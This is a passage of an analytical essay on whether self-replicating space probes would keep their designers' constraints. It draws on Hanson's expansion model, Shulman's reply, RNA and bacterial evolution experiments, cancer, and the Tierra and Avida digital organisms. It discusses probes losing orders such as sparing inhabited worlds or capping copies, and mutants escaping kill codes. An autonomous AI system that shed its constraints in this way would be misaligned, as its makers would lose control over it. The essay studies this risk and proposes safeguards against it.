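Each of these studies assumes that predators arise and follows what they do, but none derives how often damage would produce one. Chen, Ni and Ong come nearest, because they suppose that a probe turns predator when it no longer recognises the originals as its own kind. The mutants in the equations recognise each other and eat only strangers, so their recognition program has been changed but not destroyed. Random damage would produce such a change less often than it would destroy the program. Losing the program, which premise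 (2) would make likely, could also turn a probe into a predator if probes treat anything unrecognised as raw material, but that probe would take apart its own offspring too.

They advise designers to keep the recognition program separate from the program that gathers material. They fear that linking the two, such as through a kill code that stops heavily mutated probes from gathering material, would make it likelier for one mutation to affect both programs and produce a predator that could feed only on the originals. The total number of probes would then rise and fall instead of growing exponentially. This is good advice for someone who wants as many probes as possible. It doesn't weaken the case for tying copying to an intact specification when the aim is to make probes obey their constraints, because exponential growth by mutants would then be a failure.

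### What the frontier rewards

*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), gives the most detailed account of selection during an expansion, and it does not rely on random damage. The paper assumes that colonists' values vary or can change. It also assumes that each colony acts for itself, that nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star, and that the expansion has gone on long enough for the fastest strategies to reach the front.

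In his model, a colony gathers material for some time and then launches N seeds, most of which die on the way. If A seeds must set out for one to arrive, the colony founds N/A new colonies on average. At the front, this average must be exactly one. If colonies there founded two each, some could launch earlier or send their seeds further, and still keep their line going despite growing more slowly. Those colonies would pull ahead and become the new front, and this would continue until no spare growth was left to trade for speed.

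A mutant that copies more gains much less in speed than in numbers, and speed decides who holds the frontier. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds, and each runs the same risk of destruction in every light year. In Hanson's model, a mutant colony that launches 10 per cent more seeds can send them about 1.4 per cent further and still expect one to survive. Its descendants spread at most 1.4 per cent faster, because longer flights also take more time.

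Hanson compares the result to a wildfire. The colonists use up whatever supports fast growth and leave the rest, including resources that could be developed with patient work. Those who fall behind hurry after the front if they keep their ancestors' preferences. They value a place near the front above everything else, which is close to the single-minded drive in step (5). Only their values are simple, though. The rest of their design is as elaborate as ever, and they choose their targets, speeds and launch dates and adjust them as free stars become scarce.

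The model also allows for other values behind the front. Hanson notes that a second, slower wave could live on what the first had passed over, and that its colonists would have quite different preferences. They might descend from first-wave colonists whose preferences had changed by mutation. If they moved at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, they would reach about half as much space. He lists slower waves, changes in the preferences of colonists left behind, and cooperation between colonies among the matters that still needed study. Hanson (2008) later writes that the mix of temperaments among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era; without such coordination, selection determines the mix.

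The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on a frontier. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argues that competition could favour agents that don't engage in the activities people value, such as play or conversation for its own sake, because these use up resources. He thinks only a "singleton", a single authority able to prevent serious challenges to its rule, could reliably control such competition.

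In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, replied to the frontier argument by asking how much rich values would slow a civilisation's expansion. He imagined one civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another that wants only to expand. The first civilisation's probes can expand at nearly full speed, hold on to the stars they reach, and wait to create happy lives until there is little left to settle.

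Until then, the only disadvantage is having to carry the instructions. A probe needs a huge amount of knowledge anyway, so Shulman estimates that the extra instructions would add perhaps a billionth to its memory and slow it by perhaps a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the pure expanders would be a hundredth of a light year ahead. With an advantage of one in a trillion per generation, they would need about nine trillion generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 probes to half of them. The expansion of space puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the competition for new galaxies would end long before that.

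The reply is convincing for aims that agents can postpone. It also answers much of Bostrom's worry, provided the agents can keep what they have gained until they want to use it. If rivals could seize settled stars, the owners would have to keep devoting resources to defence and might never be able to stop competing.

A probe can't put off obeying constraints that apply during the expansion. An order to spare inhabited worlds would barely slow its spread if such worlds were rare. If one star in a million had one, a mutant that ignored the order would gain at most about one extra star per million, and mutants would need some nine million generations to go from 1 in 10,000 to equal numbers. A cap on copies would be a more serious disadvantage wherever more copies could be turned into speed, because it limits exactly what selection favors during the expansion, and a probe couldn't avoid that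 disadvantage by being patient.

Postponing an aim also exposes it to random damage. Throughout the expansion, a probe that will build happy worlds at the end behaves just like one that has lost the instructions to do so, so selection doesn't favour either. If the instructions take up 100,000 bits and copying gets one bit in a billion wrong, about 86 per cent of lines will have damaged instructions after 20,000 generations. Shulman relies on error-correcting codes to prevent this, and they would be enough. At an error rate of 10^-15 per bit, only about two lines in a million would have damaged instructions. He also suggests that the probes could carry only an order to obey instructions that follow behind the frontier, which would leave fewer bits for errors to damage.

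A planning probe has some protection even without the codes, because a planner left with no purpose usually stops copying, and other probes take the next stars instead. Selection at the frontier therefore preserves any aim that gives a planner a reason to expand, such as filling the universe with happy lives, or turning every asteroid into bolts if the probe counts the bolts its descendants make. Planners with either aim have no advantage in the race to the next star over one that wants only to copy itself.

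## Genomes and cells that lost functions and kept copying

Nobody has built self-copying probes, but biologists have for decades studied molecules, bacteria and tumours that copy themselves with errors. None of these has values, so comparing them to probes depends on which of their parts we match to a probe's constraints and which to its copying machinery.

### Viral RNA with a borrowed copying enzyme

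The experiment closest to the argument used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Some of those genes have functions other than copying, such as encoding the coat that protects the virus between cells. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put the bare RNA into a test tube with raw material and replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. They asked what would happen if the molecules only had to multiply as fast as they could.

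They let copying run for 20 minutes, moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and repeated this for 74 transfers. They later shortened the runs to five minutes to favour the molecules that the enzyme finished copying soonest. Each transfer diluted the RNA about twelvefold, so the RNA doubled about 270 times over the 74 transfers if it regained its former quantity each time.

After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the ninth, full-length molecules had disappeared. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length, and new molecules appeared 15 times as fast. The shorter length accounts for about a sixfold gain. The enzyme also joined letters 2.6 times as fast on the new RNA, which suggested to Mills and colleagues that the molecule now worked better with the enzyme.

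The 1967 paper reports a final weight of about 170,000 daltons, which corresponds to a little over 500 letters. *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) gives the final length as 550 of the original 3,600 letters. Many accounts, including the review *Viruses and Evolution*, give it as 218, but that figure appears to belong to midivariant RNA, a different molecule that Spiegelman's group sequenced in 1973.

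The genes for the coat and for infecting cells correspond to a probe's aims, because the RNA no longer needed them to get copied. But the RNA also lost the gene for making replicase. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, all three original genes disappeared, and the stretch that replicase recognises remained. The experimenters supplied the enzyme in every tube, so the RNA needed no copying machinery of its own. A comparable probe would be a memory chip delivered to somebody else's factory, which copies any chip with the right label, so the chip could lose its blueprint as well as its orders.

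The experiment gives premise (3) little support, because the copying machinery survived only because people kept adding it. It supports premise (4) much more, since molecules without the unneeded genes took over quickly. It provides little evidence about premise (2), since shorter molecules had such an advantage that they would have won even if deletions had been much rarer than insertions.

The shortened RNA also kept changing. Levisohn and Spiegelman made one of its four building blocks scarce and continued the transfers. They obtained a variant that doubled in 1.16 minutes under these conditions, compared with 1.81 minutes for an earlier one, with no significant change in length. They then added a drug that interferes with copying. After 19 more transfers, a new variant doubled in 2.0 minutes with the drug present, compared with 4.1 for its parent. Without the drug, the two were equally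 fast. Random changes had thus produced new abilities in a molecule that had already lost most of its length, but both abilities served copying, the only thing the experimenters selected for.

### RNA that must encode its own enzyme

*Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) describes a later experiment in which the starting RNA carried the gene for the main part of Qβ replicase, the enzyme that copies it. The researchers enclosed the RNA in tiny water droplets suspended in oil, along with a mixture of molecules from bacteria that could read the gene and build the enzyme. In each round, they allowed five hours of copying, then diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred them so that they merged and split. They continued for 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours.

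Copying errors soon deleted the replicase gene from some molecules. These parasites kept the two ends that replicase recognises, so replicase made from other molecules could still copy them. The parasites that dominated the later rounds were about 500 letters long, a quarter the length of the hosts, which still carried the gene. These parasites resembled the molecules from the 1967 experiment, except that another RNA now had to provide the enzyme.

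The parasites didn't take over, probably because they could multiply only in droplets that contained a host, while hosts could also multiply in droplets without parasites. By the end, three lineages of hosts and two of parasites coexisted. The enzyme from one host lineage copied members of all five. When the researchers removed that host in a follow-up experiment, one of the parasites died out. Two more long runs, which branched off from the first at about round 75, also ended with several coexisting lineages.

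Mizuuchi and colleagues point out that molecules unable to make working replicase can still multiply by using their neighbours' enzymes. In an earlier experiment by the same group, random mutations had left about 60 per cent of the hosts in this state. Von Neumann's rule that damage to the copying units is usually fatal therefore assumes that each machine copies itself with its own equipment. That assumption holds for probes that land light years apart but might not hold for probes that share a factory.

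Selection sometimes makes a genome longer. Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023), in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, started with separate RNAs that depended on each other's enzymes and saw the genes become linked in one molecule. The longer molecule takes more time to copy, but its genes stay together when a droplet splits. The encrypted blueprint would protect a probe's value specification in the same way.

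### The bias toward deletion in DNA

Biologists measure mutation bias without selection by studying pseudogenes, which are broken genes. Further mutations in a pseudogene rarely affect survival, so the ones it has accumulated show roughly how often each kind occurs. Mira, Ochman and Moran (2001) compared pseudogenes in a wide range of bacteria with working versions of the same genes in related species. In every group, deletions were more frequent than insertions and removed more DNA than insertions added.

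In *Deletional Bias across the Three Domains of Life*, Kuo and Ochman (2009) extended the comparison to 17 groups of organisms and more than 5,000 insertions and deletions. For animals and yeasts, they used other stretches of DNA that don't code for proteins. The table gives six of their results.

| Group | Insertions | Deletions | Letters gained per letter lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia* (gut bacteria) | 8 | 59 | 0.001 |
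| *Buchnera* (aphid symbionts) | 105 | 377 | 0.07 |
| *Wolbachia* (bacteria inside insect cells) | 31 | 35 | 0.93 |
| Yeasts | 374 | 801 | 0.45 |
| Fruit flies | 204 | 385 | 0.53 |
| Humans and chimpanzees | 235 | 412 | 2.08 |

Deletions outnumber insertions in all 17 groups, but the amount of DNA lost varies greatly. The primates gained DNA overall because a few long insertions outweighed many short deletions. One insertion in the chimpanzee genome was 1,102 letters long and contained transposable elements, sequences that can copy themselves to other places in a genome.

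These numbers support premise (2) for bacteria, but they also show that the bias depends on how an organism copies and repairs its DNA. A digital memory with a fixed address for every bit could have no deletions of this kind. The counts also measure lost DNA, not lost function, and a gene usually stops working long before its DNA disappears. The bacterium that causes leprosy still carries more than 1,000 recognisable pseudogenes, and one pseudogene in *Buchnera* has lasted at least 50 million years with little further loss.

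### Symbionts that kept their service

*Buchnera* lives inside aphids and makes nutrients missing from their diet. Its genome has about 640,000 letters, compared with 4.6 million in its relative *E. coli*. Mira and colleagues found evidence against the idea that selection shrank the genome by favouring cells with less DNA to copy. Such selection should have shortened the gaps between genes in *Buchnera*. They measured 194 gaps between genes that lie side by side in both species, and the average length was 31.7 letters in *Buchnera* and 30.8 in *E. coli*. Across 22 species, bacteria with small genomes did not divide faster than those with large ones.

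They concluded that the genome shrank because selection had stopped preserving many genes. An aphid provides shelter and much of what a free-living bacterium must make for itself. Once *Buchnera* no longer needed a gene, random errors broke it, and the bias toward deletion slowly removed what was left. Premise (2) predicts the same decay for an order that makes no difference to copying. The decay is faster in small populations inside hosts, where slightly harmful mutations can persist by chance.

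But the genes that survive are not always the ones for copying. *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex* describes strains of *Sulcia*, a bacterium that lives in leafhoppers. These strains have 193 protein-coding genes, 43 of which make eight of the ten amino acids that the insect must get from elsewhere. Only three copy or repair DNA, and two of those belong to a system that corrects copying errors. Related strains in other insects keep seven genes for copying and repair.

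If feeding the host represents an aim and copying DNA represents the copying machinery, what happened to *Sulcia* is roughly the opposite of premise (3). Selection among insects explains why. A leafhopper whose bacteria stop making amino acids has fewer offspring, and those bacteria die out with its line. The bacteria can survive losing copying genes if the host provides substitutes. *Nasuia*, also found in leafhoppers, had the smallest bacterial genome listed in *Morphology, ultrastructure, genomics, and phylogeny of Euplotes vanleeuwenhoeki sp. nov*, at 112,031 letters. According to the same paper, genomes below 500,000 letters occur in partnerships that seem to be old and that benefit the host.

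In 2025 Takuro Nakayama's team at the University of Tsukuba described *Sukunaarchaeum*, a microbe that had lost all recognisable genes for processing nutrients and for growth. It probably lives as a parasite and takes what it needs from another cell. Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025) reports that its genome has only 238,000 letters of DNA, less than half as many as the smallest genome previously known among archaea, the branch of single-celled life to which it belongs. More than half of the genome is used to copy the microbe's DNA and read its genes.

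*Sukunaarchaeum* is the closest known organism to a bare replicator. Biologists know it only from DNA found with a single plankton cell, and nobody has seen the organism or identified its host. A large part of its genome matches no known genes. The team thinks that many of the unmatched genes code for large proteins that help it interact with its host, though an outside expert told Quanta Magazine that some could be metabolic genes that have changed beyond recognition. If the team is right, selection has preserved a second elaborate set of parts because a parasite has to get supplies from its host.

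Patescibacteria, a broader group of tiny groundwater bacteria, also tend to keep genes for copying. *Small and mighty* reports that they have about 53 genes for handling genetic information, compared with about 69 in other bacteria, even though their genomes are much smaller.

The functions a shrinking genome keeps therefore depend on what its surroundings provide and demand. A host can supply food to *Sukunaarchaeum* and copying proteins to *Sulcia*, but a probe at an empty star would have no host to supply what it lost. It would have to keep its mining, navigation and power systems as well as its factory. But it would also have no host that would die out if it stopped surveying or sparing inhabited worlds.

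### Twelve losses and one gain in Lenski's flasks

Most of the losses in symbionts happened millions of years ago, but the biologist Richard Lenski has observed such losses directly. In 1988 he founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid that contains a little glucose, and the bacteria go through between six and seven generations before the glucose runs out. The researchers freeze samples along the way so that they can compare descendants with ancestors or start again from an earlier point. The populations have passed 75,000 generations.

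The bacteria began with genes for feeding on ribose, another sugar, which the flasks never contained. All 12 populations lost the ability to use it within 2,000 generations. In 2001 Vaughn Cooper, Lenski and colleagues reported that about one cell in 20,000 lost the ribose genes in each generation, far more often than cells usually lose a single function. A mobile piece of DNA next to those genes could insert a copy of itself among them, and the cell's machinery sometimes then cut out the DNA between the two copies. The mutants also competed 1 to 2 per cent better than their parents.

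These figures let us separate mutation bias from selection. If losing the ribose genes had not affected growth, only about 10 per cent of cells would have lacked them after 2,000 generations. If mutants arose at the same rate but grew 1.5 per cent faster, they would make up half of the population in about 500 generations and nearly all of it well before 2,000. The ribose genes fit the argument unusually well because errors deleted them easily and their loss helped the bacteria multiply.

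Many other unused functions lasted much longer. In 2014 Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx tested how well the bacteria grew on various foods after 50,000 generations on glucose. Declines were less common than earlier tests had suggested, and growth on many of the foods had improved. The declines were concentrated in populations with high mutation rates, which had lost part of their DNA repair. Leiby and Marx concluded that mutations accumulating in unused genes caused most of the declines, and they found little sign that losing those genes helped the bacteria grow on glucose. The equivalent in a probe is a neutral constraint that lasts a long time, until errors disable the probe's checker.

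The most famous change in the experiment was the gain of a new ability. The liquid also contains citrate, which ordinary *E. coli* can't live on when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to live on it and grew far denser than the other 11, which still can't. Each population lost ribose use at a rate of at least once per 2,000 generations, while citrate use arose once in about 900,000 generations across all 12 combined.

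*E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was active only without oxygen. A duplication placed a second copy beside a control sequence that works when oxygen is present. Zachary Blount, who led this research with Lenski, found that earlier mutations in the same population had made the new ability more likely to evolve. When his team reran evolution from frozen samples, none of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells produced the ability, but cells from some later samples did.

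Such gains are rarer under some conditions than others. In 2016 a team led by Scott Minnich at the University of Idaho grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and obtained 46 independent mutants that could use it, the earliest within about a dozen generations. None came from a strain that lacked the gene for the transport protein. Random changes did not build a replacement for the missing part, but they could quickly put an existing part to new use when selection strongly favoured the result. The rival view relies on this kind of gain.

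### Cancer requires gains as well as losses

The cells in the long-term experiment always competed with one another, but an animal's cells normally don't because their genes restrain them. Cancer begins when some of those restraints fail. Tumour suppressors, the genes that most resemble constraints, slow cell division, help repair DNA or make a damaged cell destroy itself. The best-known one, p53, is mutated in about half of human cancers. Cancer cells copy themselves with the same machinery that every dividing cell uses.

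Oncogenes, by contrast, are altered versions of normal genes that drive a cell to divide when it shouldn't. In a 2013 review, Bert Vogelstein and colleagues counted 125 genes in which small mutations can promote cancer, and estimated that a typical tumour carries two to eight such mutations. They classified 71 of the genes as tumour suppressors, which promote cancer when they lose their function, and 54 as oncogenes. Loss of function is therefore somewhat more common on this list, but many of the genes promote cancer in other ways.

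The mutations themselves fit premise (2) better. Damage almost anywhere along a tumour suppressor can disable it, whereas the changes that activate an oncogene are concentrated in a few places. In the RAS genes, for instance, most are at three positions. A RAS protein normally signals a cell to divide for a short time and then switches itself off. The cancer-causing changes usually disable the off switch and leave the rest working. The protein has therefore lost a function, and as a result the cell gets a constant signal to divide.

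Since most of our genes come in two copies, a cell generally has to lose both copies of a tumour suppressor to lose its function, while altering one copy of an oncogene is enough to activate it. In a simplified example, each division has a one in a million chance of breaking a given copy of a suppressor and a one in 100 million chance of activating an oncogene. After 100 divisions, a line of cells has about a one in 100 million chance of having lost both suppressor copies, but a one in a million chance of having activated the oncogene. Because the suppressor has a backup copy, losing it completely is 100 times less likely than activating the oncogene, even though breaking one copy is 100 times more likely. Real cells often lose the remaining copy in one large deletion, which narrows the difference.

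To divide without limit, a cell must also counteract the shortening of its telomeres, which Ellery used as a model for his copy counter. Between 85 and 90 per cent of tumours have active telomerase, the enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and many of the rest lengthen their telomeres in another way. Most ordinary body cells carry an intact gene for the enzyme but keep it switched off. In 2013 two teams found that many melanomas, a type of skin cancer, have a change to one of two DNA letters next to the gene. Either change creates a place where proteins that switch on genes can attach.

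In 1999, William Hahn, Robert Weinberg and colleagues showed that gained and lost functions can together make a human cell cancerous. They turned normal cells into tumour cells by adding an active telomerase gene, a viral gene whose protein disables p53 and another tumour suppressor, and an oncogenic form of RAS. The cells formed tumours in mice only when they had all three genes.

Telomerase shows that one small change can reset a limit on copying if the machinery to do so is already present. Humans can't discard the telomerase gene, because the cells that produce eggs and sperm need it to start each generation with long telomeres. The makers of a self-copying probe would do better to build its full-length tail themselves and give it no routine for making one.

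### A dog tumour that outlived its dog

Most tumours die with their host, but the cells of canine transmissible venereal tumour pass from dog to dog, mostly through mating. The cancer began in a single dog thousands of years ago and has since spread around the world, and all of its tumours descend from that dog's cells.

Elizabeth Murchison and colleagues sequenced two of these tumours in 2014 and estimated that the line had accumulated about 1.9 million single-letter mutations and lost more than 600 genes. Its cells no longer do anything for a dog's body, but they still divide. According to the argument, a probe that lost its aims but kept a working factory would end up in a similar state.

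In 2019 Adrian Baez-Ortega, Murchison and colleagues compared the protein-coding DNA of 546 such tumours and estimated that the cancer arose between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago. They found little sign that new mutations were still helping it spread. They could detect selection against harmful mutations only in genes that cells need to survive. Damage to other genes had built up largely by chance, as had damage to the surviving probes' constraints.

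At least five times, the dog tumour's cells have also replaced worn mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, with mitochondria from dogs they infected. A cancer can take working replacements from the healthy cells around it, but an isolated probe would have to carry its own spares. The tumour also hasn't become more and more aggressive and deadly. Many dogs eventually clear it, and a tumour that killed its host quickly would have less time to spread.

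### Complexity that accumulates without a benefit

Accumulated damage does not always leave a simpler system. The fungal ring is one exception, explained by the theory of constructive neutral evolution. Arlin Stoltzfus named the theory in 1999, building on earlier work by Patrick Covello and Michael Gray. One of its main examples comes from trypanosomes, the single-celled parasites that cause sleeping sickness.

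Trypanosomes can't build proteins directly from the RNA copies of some of their genes. They must first edit the copies by adding and removing U, one of RNA's four letters. For one gene, they insert 547 Us and delete 41, so more than half of the final message comes from editing. Other organisms make much the same protein from a gene that needs no editing.

According to the theory, some enzymes could already edit RNA, perhaps because they did another job. An error then deleted a letter from a gene. Normally this would have been fatal, but editing put the letter back in the RNA, so the cell survived and the damaged gene spread by chance. From then on, any cell with that gene would die if it lost the ability to edit. More such errors followed, and each made it harder to go back, because the cell could do without editing only if all the right letters were restored to the gene.

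The process depends on the same imbalance as premise (2), but here the damage makes the cell's existing equipment indispensable instead of reducing it. It is hard to prove that this happened without any benefit at the time, and some biologists suspect that editing helps trypanosomes control their genes. In 2020, Georg Hochberg and colleagues found support for part of the mechanism in proteins that work in pairs. The surfaces hidden between the partners accumulate water-repelling parts that would be harmful if exposed, so the proteins become stuck as pairs even when pairing does nothing useful.

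A probe could acquire dependencies in the same way. Suppose it finds fuel with a simple ice detector and recognises inhabited worlds with a more complex sensor program that can also identify ice. If errors destroy the ice detector, the probe can still refuel if its software can use the other program. From then on, any descendant that loses that program will run out of fuel, so selection preserves the program. Selection does not preserve the order to spare inhabited worlds, because a probe can find ice without obeying it.

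## Programs that copy themselves with errors

Biologists and computer scientists also study short computer programs that copy themselves, often called digital organisms. An experiment usually starts with one such program, which copies its instructions into free memory one at a time. Some of the copies contain random errors. The programs take turns on the processor, and when memory fills up, new copies replace old ones. Programs that need less processor time to copy themselves, or get more of it, become more common. Researchers can save every mutant and see which instruction changed.

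*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, one of the first such systems. Tierra simulates a computer with room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote a single ancestor program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself. The program finds the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory that size. It then copies itself into the block, releases the copy and starts again. Once memory is about 80 per cent full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that often fail to carry out an instruction.

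Ray usually set the copying error rate at one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so between 3 and 8 per cent of the ancestor's copies contained an error. The system also flipped bits at random throughout the memory, which Ray compared to damage from cosmic rays. The ancestor had no constraints and no aim except copying itself, which is the state that step (5) predicts for damaged probes. Tierra therefore shows how errors affect a machine that is already in that state.

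### Parasites without copying code

Within a few million processor steps, errors typically produced programs that had lost their copying code. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the marker 1100, and the program ends with the marker 1110. Flipping one bit can change the 1100 to 1110. The program then locates its end at the start of the copying routine, calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and leaves the routine out of its offspring.

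A 45-instruction program can't copy itself alone, but Tierra lets programs run their neighbours' instructions, though not overwrite them. When the short program calls a copying routine, the system searches nearby memory for the right marker, finds it in an 80-instruction neighbour, and uses the neighbour's routine to copy the short program. Ray called such short programs parasites. When their hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within reach, so they die off and the hosts recover. The parasites, like the RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes, are an exception to premise (3) because something else copied them. A lone probe couldn't be an exception in this way, because it would have nothing else to copy it.

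One flipped bit can also delete 35 instructions, as happened with the parasites. Giving every bit a fixed address prevents errors from shifting the text, but it doesn't prevent this kind of deletion if the machine measures its own memory before copying it. A probe that searched for a marker to find the end of its value specification could lose half the text at once. An error-correcting code would help only if it repaired the marker before copying began.

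Other programs later evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite borrowed the copying routine of one of these programs, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy that program instead of the parasite. The parasites died out. Then 61-instruction programs evolved that could copy themselves only beside close relatives, and later 27-instruction cheats got between the relatives and intercepted control of their processors. All of these programs only made copies, so a lineage with only copying left can still evolve elaborate ways to copy.

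### Why Tierra's programs shrank

The shortest programs in Tierra that could copy themselves without help were much shorter than the 80-instruction ancestor. Ray reported in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that in runs favouring small programs, the programs stopped shrinking at 22 instructions in the best case and at 27 or 30 in others. A 22-instruction program needed 146 processor steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for the ancestor. A file list distributed with Tierra and archived by DiscMaster describes one 22-instruction program as the smallest non-parasite to evolve. Much of the ancestor could be cut because 48 of its instructions served only as parts of markers.

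The programs shrank because Ray gave each one an equal share of processor time, so shorter programs finished copying sooner. In other runs, he made each program's share proportional to its length, so that being short gave no advantage. Programs then stayed at around 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion processor steps, before suddenly growing to between 400 and 800 instructions. When Ray favoured long programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Mutation bias can't explain the shrinkage, because the same kinds of error also occurred when programs grew.

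Programs sometimes became shorter without becoming simpler. After 15 billion steps, one run contained a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions, rather than one, on each pass through its loop, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished. Ray considers its method much more complex than the ancestor's.

Two populations went extinct soon after long programs, of 700 to 1,400 instructions, took over. Ray had not lowered the error rate as the programs grew. At his usual rates, a 1,400-instruction program would get 0.6 to 1.4 flipped bits per copy, compared with less than 0.1 for the ancestor. If every error is fatal, a line that doubles every generation can survive an average of at most 0.69 errors per copy, so these programs were probably close to their error threshold.

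### An evolved function and its reward

In Avida, a later system, programs can do more than copy themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen were needed for copying and the rest did nothing. A program could earn extra processor time by reading in numbers and returning the correct result of a logical operation on them. Each of the two easiest operations doubled the program's speed. The hardest, EQU, which returns a 1 wherever the bits of two 32-bit numbers match, made it 32 times as fast.

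EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers rewarded all nine operations, and in none of another 50 when they rewarded only EQU. But the second group produced more variants than the first, about 21.5 million per population on average compared with 12.2 million, because its programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster.

The simpler operations helped because EQU could reuse their parts. In 19 of the 23 populations, the first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. This supports the rival view that damage can redirect a complex aim already in memory as well as erase it. But in 20 of the 23 populations, the step that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler operation.

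EQU was also much easier to lose than to gain. In one population that Lenski and colleagues examined closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 destroyed the function. Avida miscopied 0.25 per cent of instructions, so if every copying error in those 35 also destroyed the function, about 8 per cent of copies would have lost EQU. Without selection, half the population would have lacked it within eight generations.

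Yet EQU lasted for the rest of the experiment, which ran for the equivalent of more than 15,000 of the ancestor's generations. Selection removed programs that lost EQU, because they also lost the 32-fold reward for it. Premise (4) was therefore false for this function, although premise (2) was true.

A constraint that doesn't help a probe copy itself is more like the EQU operation after programs stop being rewarded for it. In 2007 Elizabeth Ostrowski, Charles Ofria and Richard Lenski tested a similar case by moving Avida programs that could perform several operations into an environment that rewarded only one. As the programs got better at that operation, they often lost the others. Most of the losses came from mutation bias, as neutral or harmful mutations accumulated, much like the decay of unused functions in *E. coli*. Selection added to the losses because a disproportionate number of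 the rarer beneficial mutations also destroyed an unused operation.

This is the best evidence from digital organisms that unrewarded functions decay. But an unused operation uses up only a few of an Avida program's processor steps, so it is more like an order never to return to the home system than like a cap on copies, which selection should remove faster.

### Programs that almost any change would break

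Ellery and Eiben wanted self-copying machines that any mutation would disable. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) raised the possibility that every mutation could be fatal to an Avida program. They generated three billion random programs, found 170 that could copy themselves, and let each evolve for 1,000 generations. Most evolved to reproduce more than twice as fast. About 3 per cent did not, and LaBar and colleagues called these "sterile". However, a program that is sterile in this sense may still survive many mutations.

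C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) came closer to a strict test in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*. They checked all 209 billion possible Avida programs of eight instructions and found 914 that copy themselves. Changing one instruction in such a program gives 200 possible variants. For 20 of the 914, none of the 200 variants can copy itself. Deleting an instruction also stops the copying, because no program of seven instructions can copy itself. Inserting one might not, so even these 20 may not be completely brittle. A brittle copier would protect a value specification only if its copying code depended on that specification, as in the encrypted blueprint.

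Each of the other 894 copiers has at least one variant that also works. If copiers were scattered randomly among the 209 billion programs, a given copier would have only about a one in a million chance of having such a variant. A small change to a working program is therefore far more likely than a random guess to produce another one. Similarly, a single flip can turn "avoid" into "approach".

A program can produce altered copies of itself even without random errors. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, found 75 copiers among a billion random programs of 15 instructions. When they switched off random errors, 53 of the 75 still produced altered offspring, because their own code copied some instructions to the wrong place. A probe's copying software could have a similar fault, which protecting its memory from cosmic rays wouldn't fix.

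They also found that, of two types of copier, the one that was better at evolving faster copying was worse at evolving new logical operations. If the same were true of probes, the lines that copied fastest would be the least likely to acquire the new purposes that Benford feared.

### Self-copiers from random code

None of the random programs in these Avida searches had a self-copying ancestor. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues went further and let copiers arise and spread in a population of random code. They filled memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. In each round, the system joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and separated them again. Instructions and data shared the same memory, so running a pair could rewrite both programs. The system did not reward any behaviour.

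In the main language used in the experiments, only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are working instructions. Stable self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Random code can therefore produce a working copier, although premise (2) makes this sound unlikely.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) found in *BFF* that about one in 29 million random 64-byte programs in a similar language copies itself. This is roughly the chance of guessing 25 bits correctly, although the whole program is 512 bits long. Only a few bytes need particular values, so an enormous number of programs work. The chance that random bits form a working goal was given earlier as N/2^k, and N can be large enough to make 2^-k alone an almost meaningless estimate.

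The proportion of programs that copy themselves also depends on which bytes are common. When the researchers drew half the bytes from the instructions and the number 64, which helps a program line up its copy, one program in 94,000 copied itself.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded in 2024 that copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. The 2026 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, disputes this. A population of interacting programs produced its first copier after about five million tests. Random mutation alone produced one faster if the researchers chose a favourable mix of bytes, but much more slowly if all bytes were equally likely. Copiers still needed interaction to spread. Chance therefore plays a larger part in producing the first copiers than the 2024 paper suggested, but only when the mix of bytes is favourable.

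Whether copiers emerge depends less on the size of the instruction set than on the length of the shortest working copier. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, and saw no copiers emerge. The shortest copiers people have written in languages like SUBLEQ are much longer. Premise (2) can therefore fail in a language with ten instructions and hold in a language with one.

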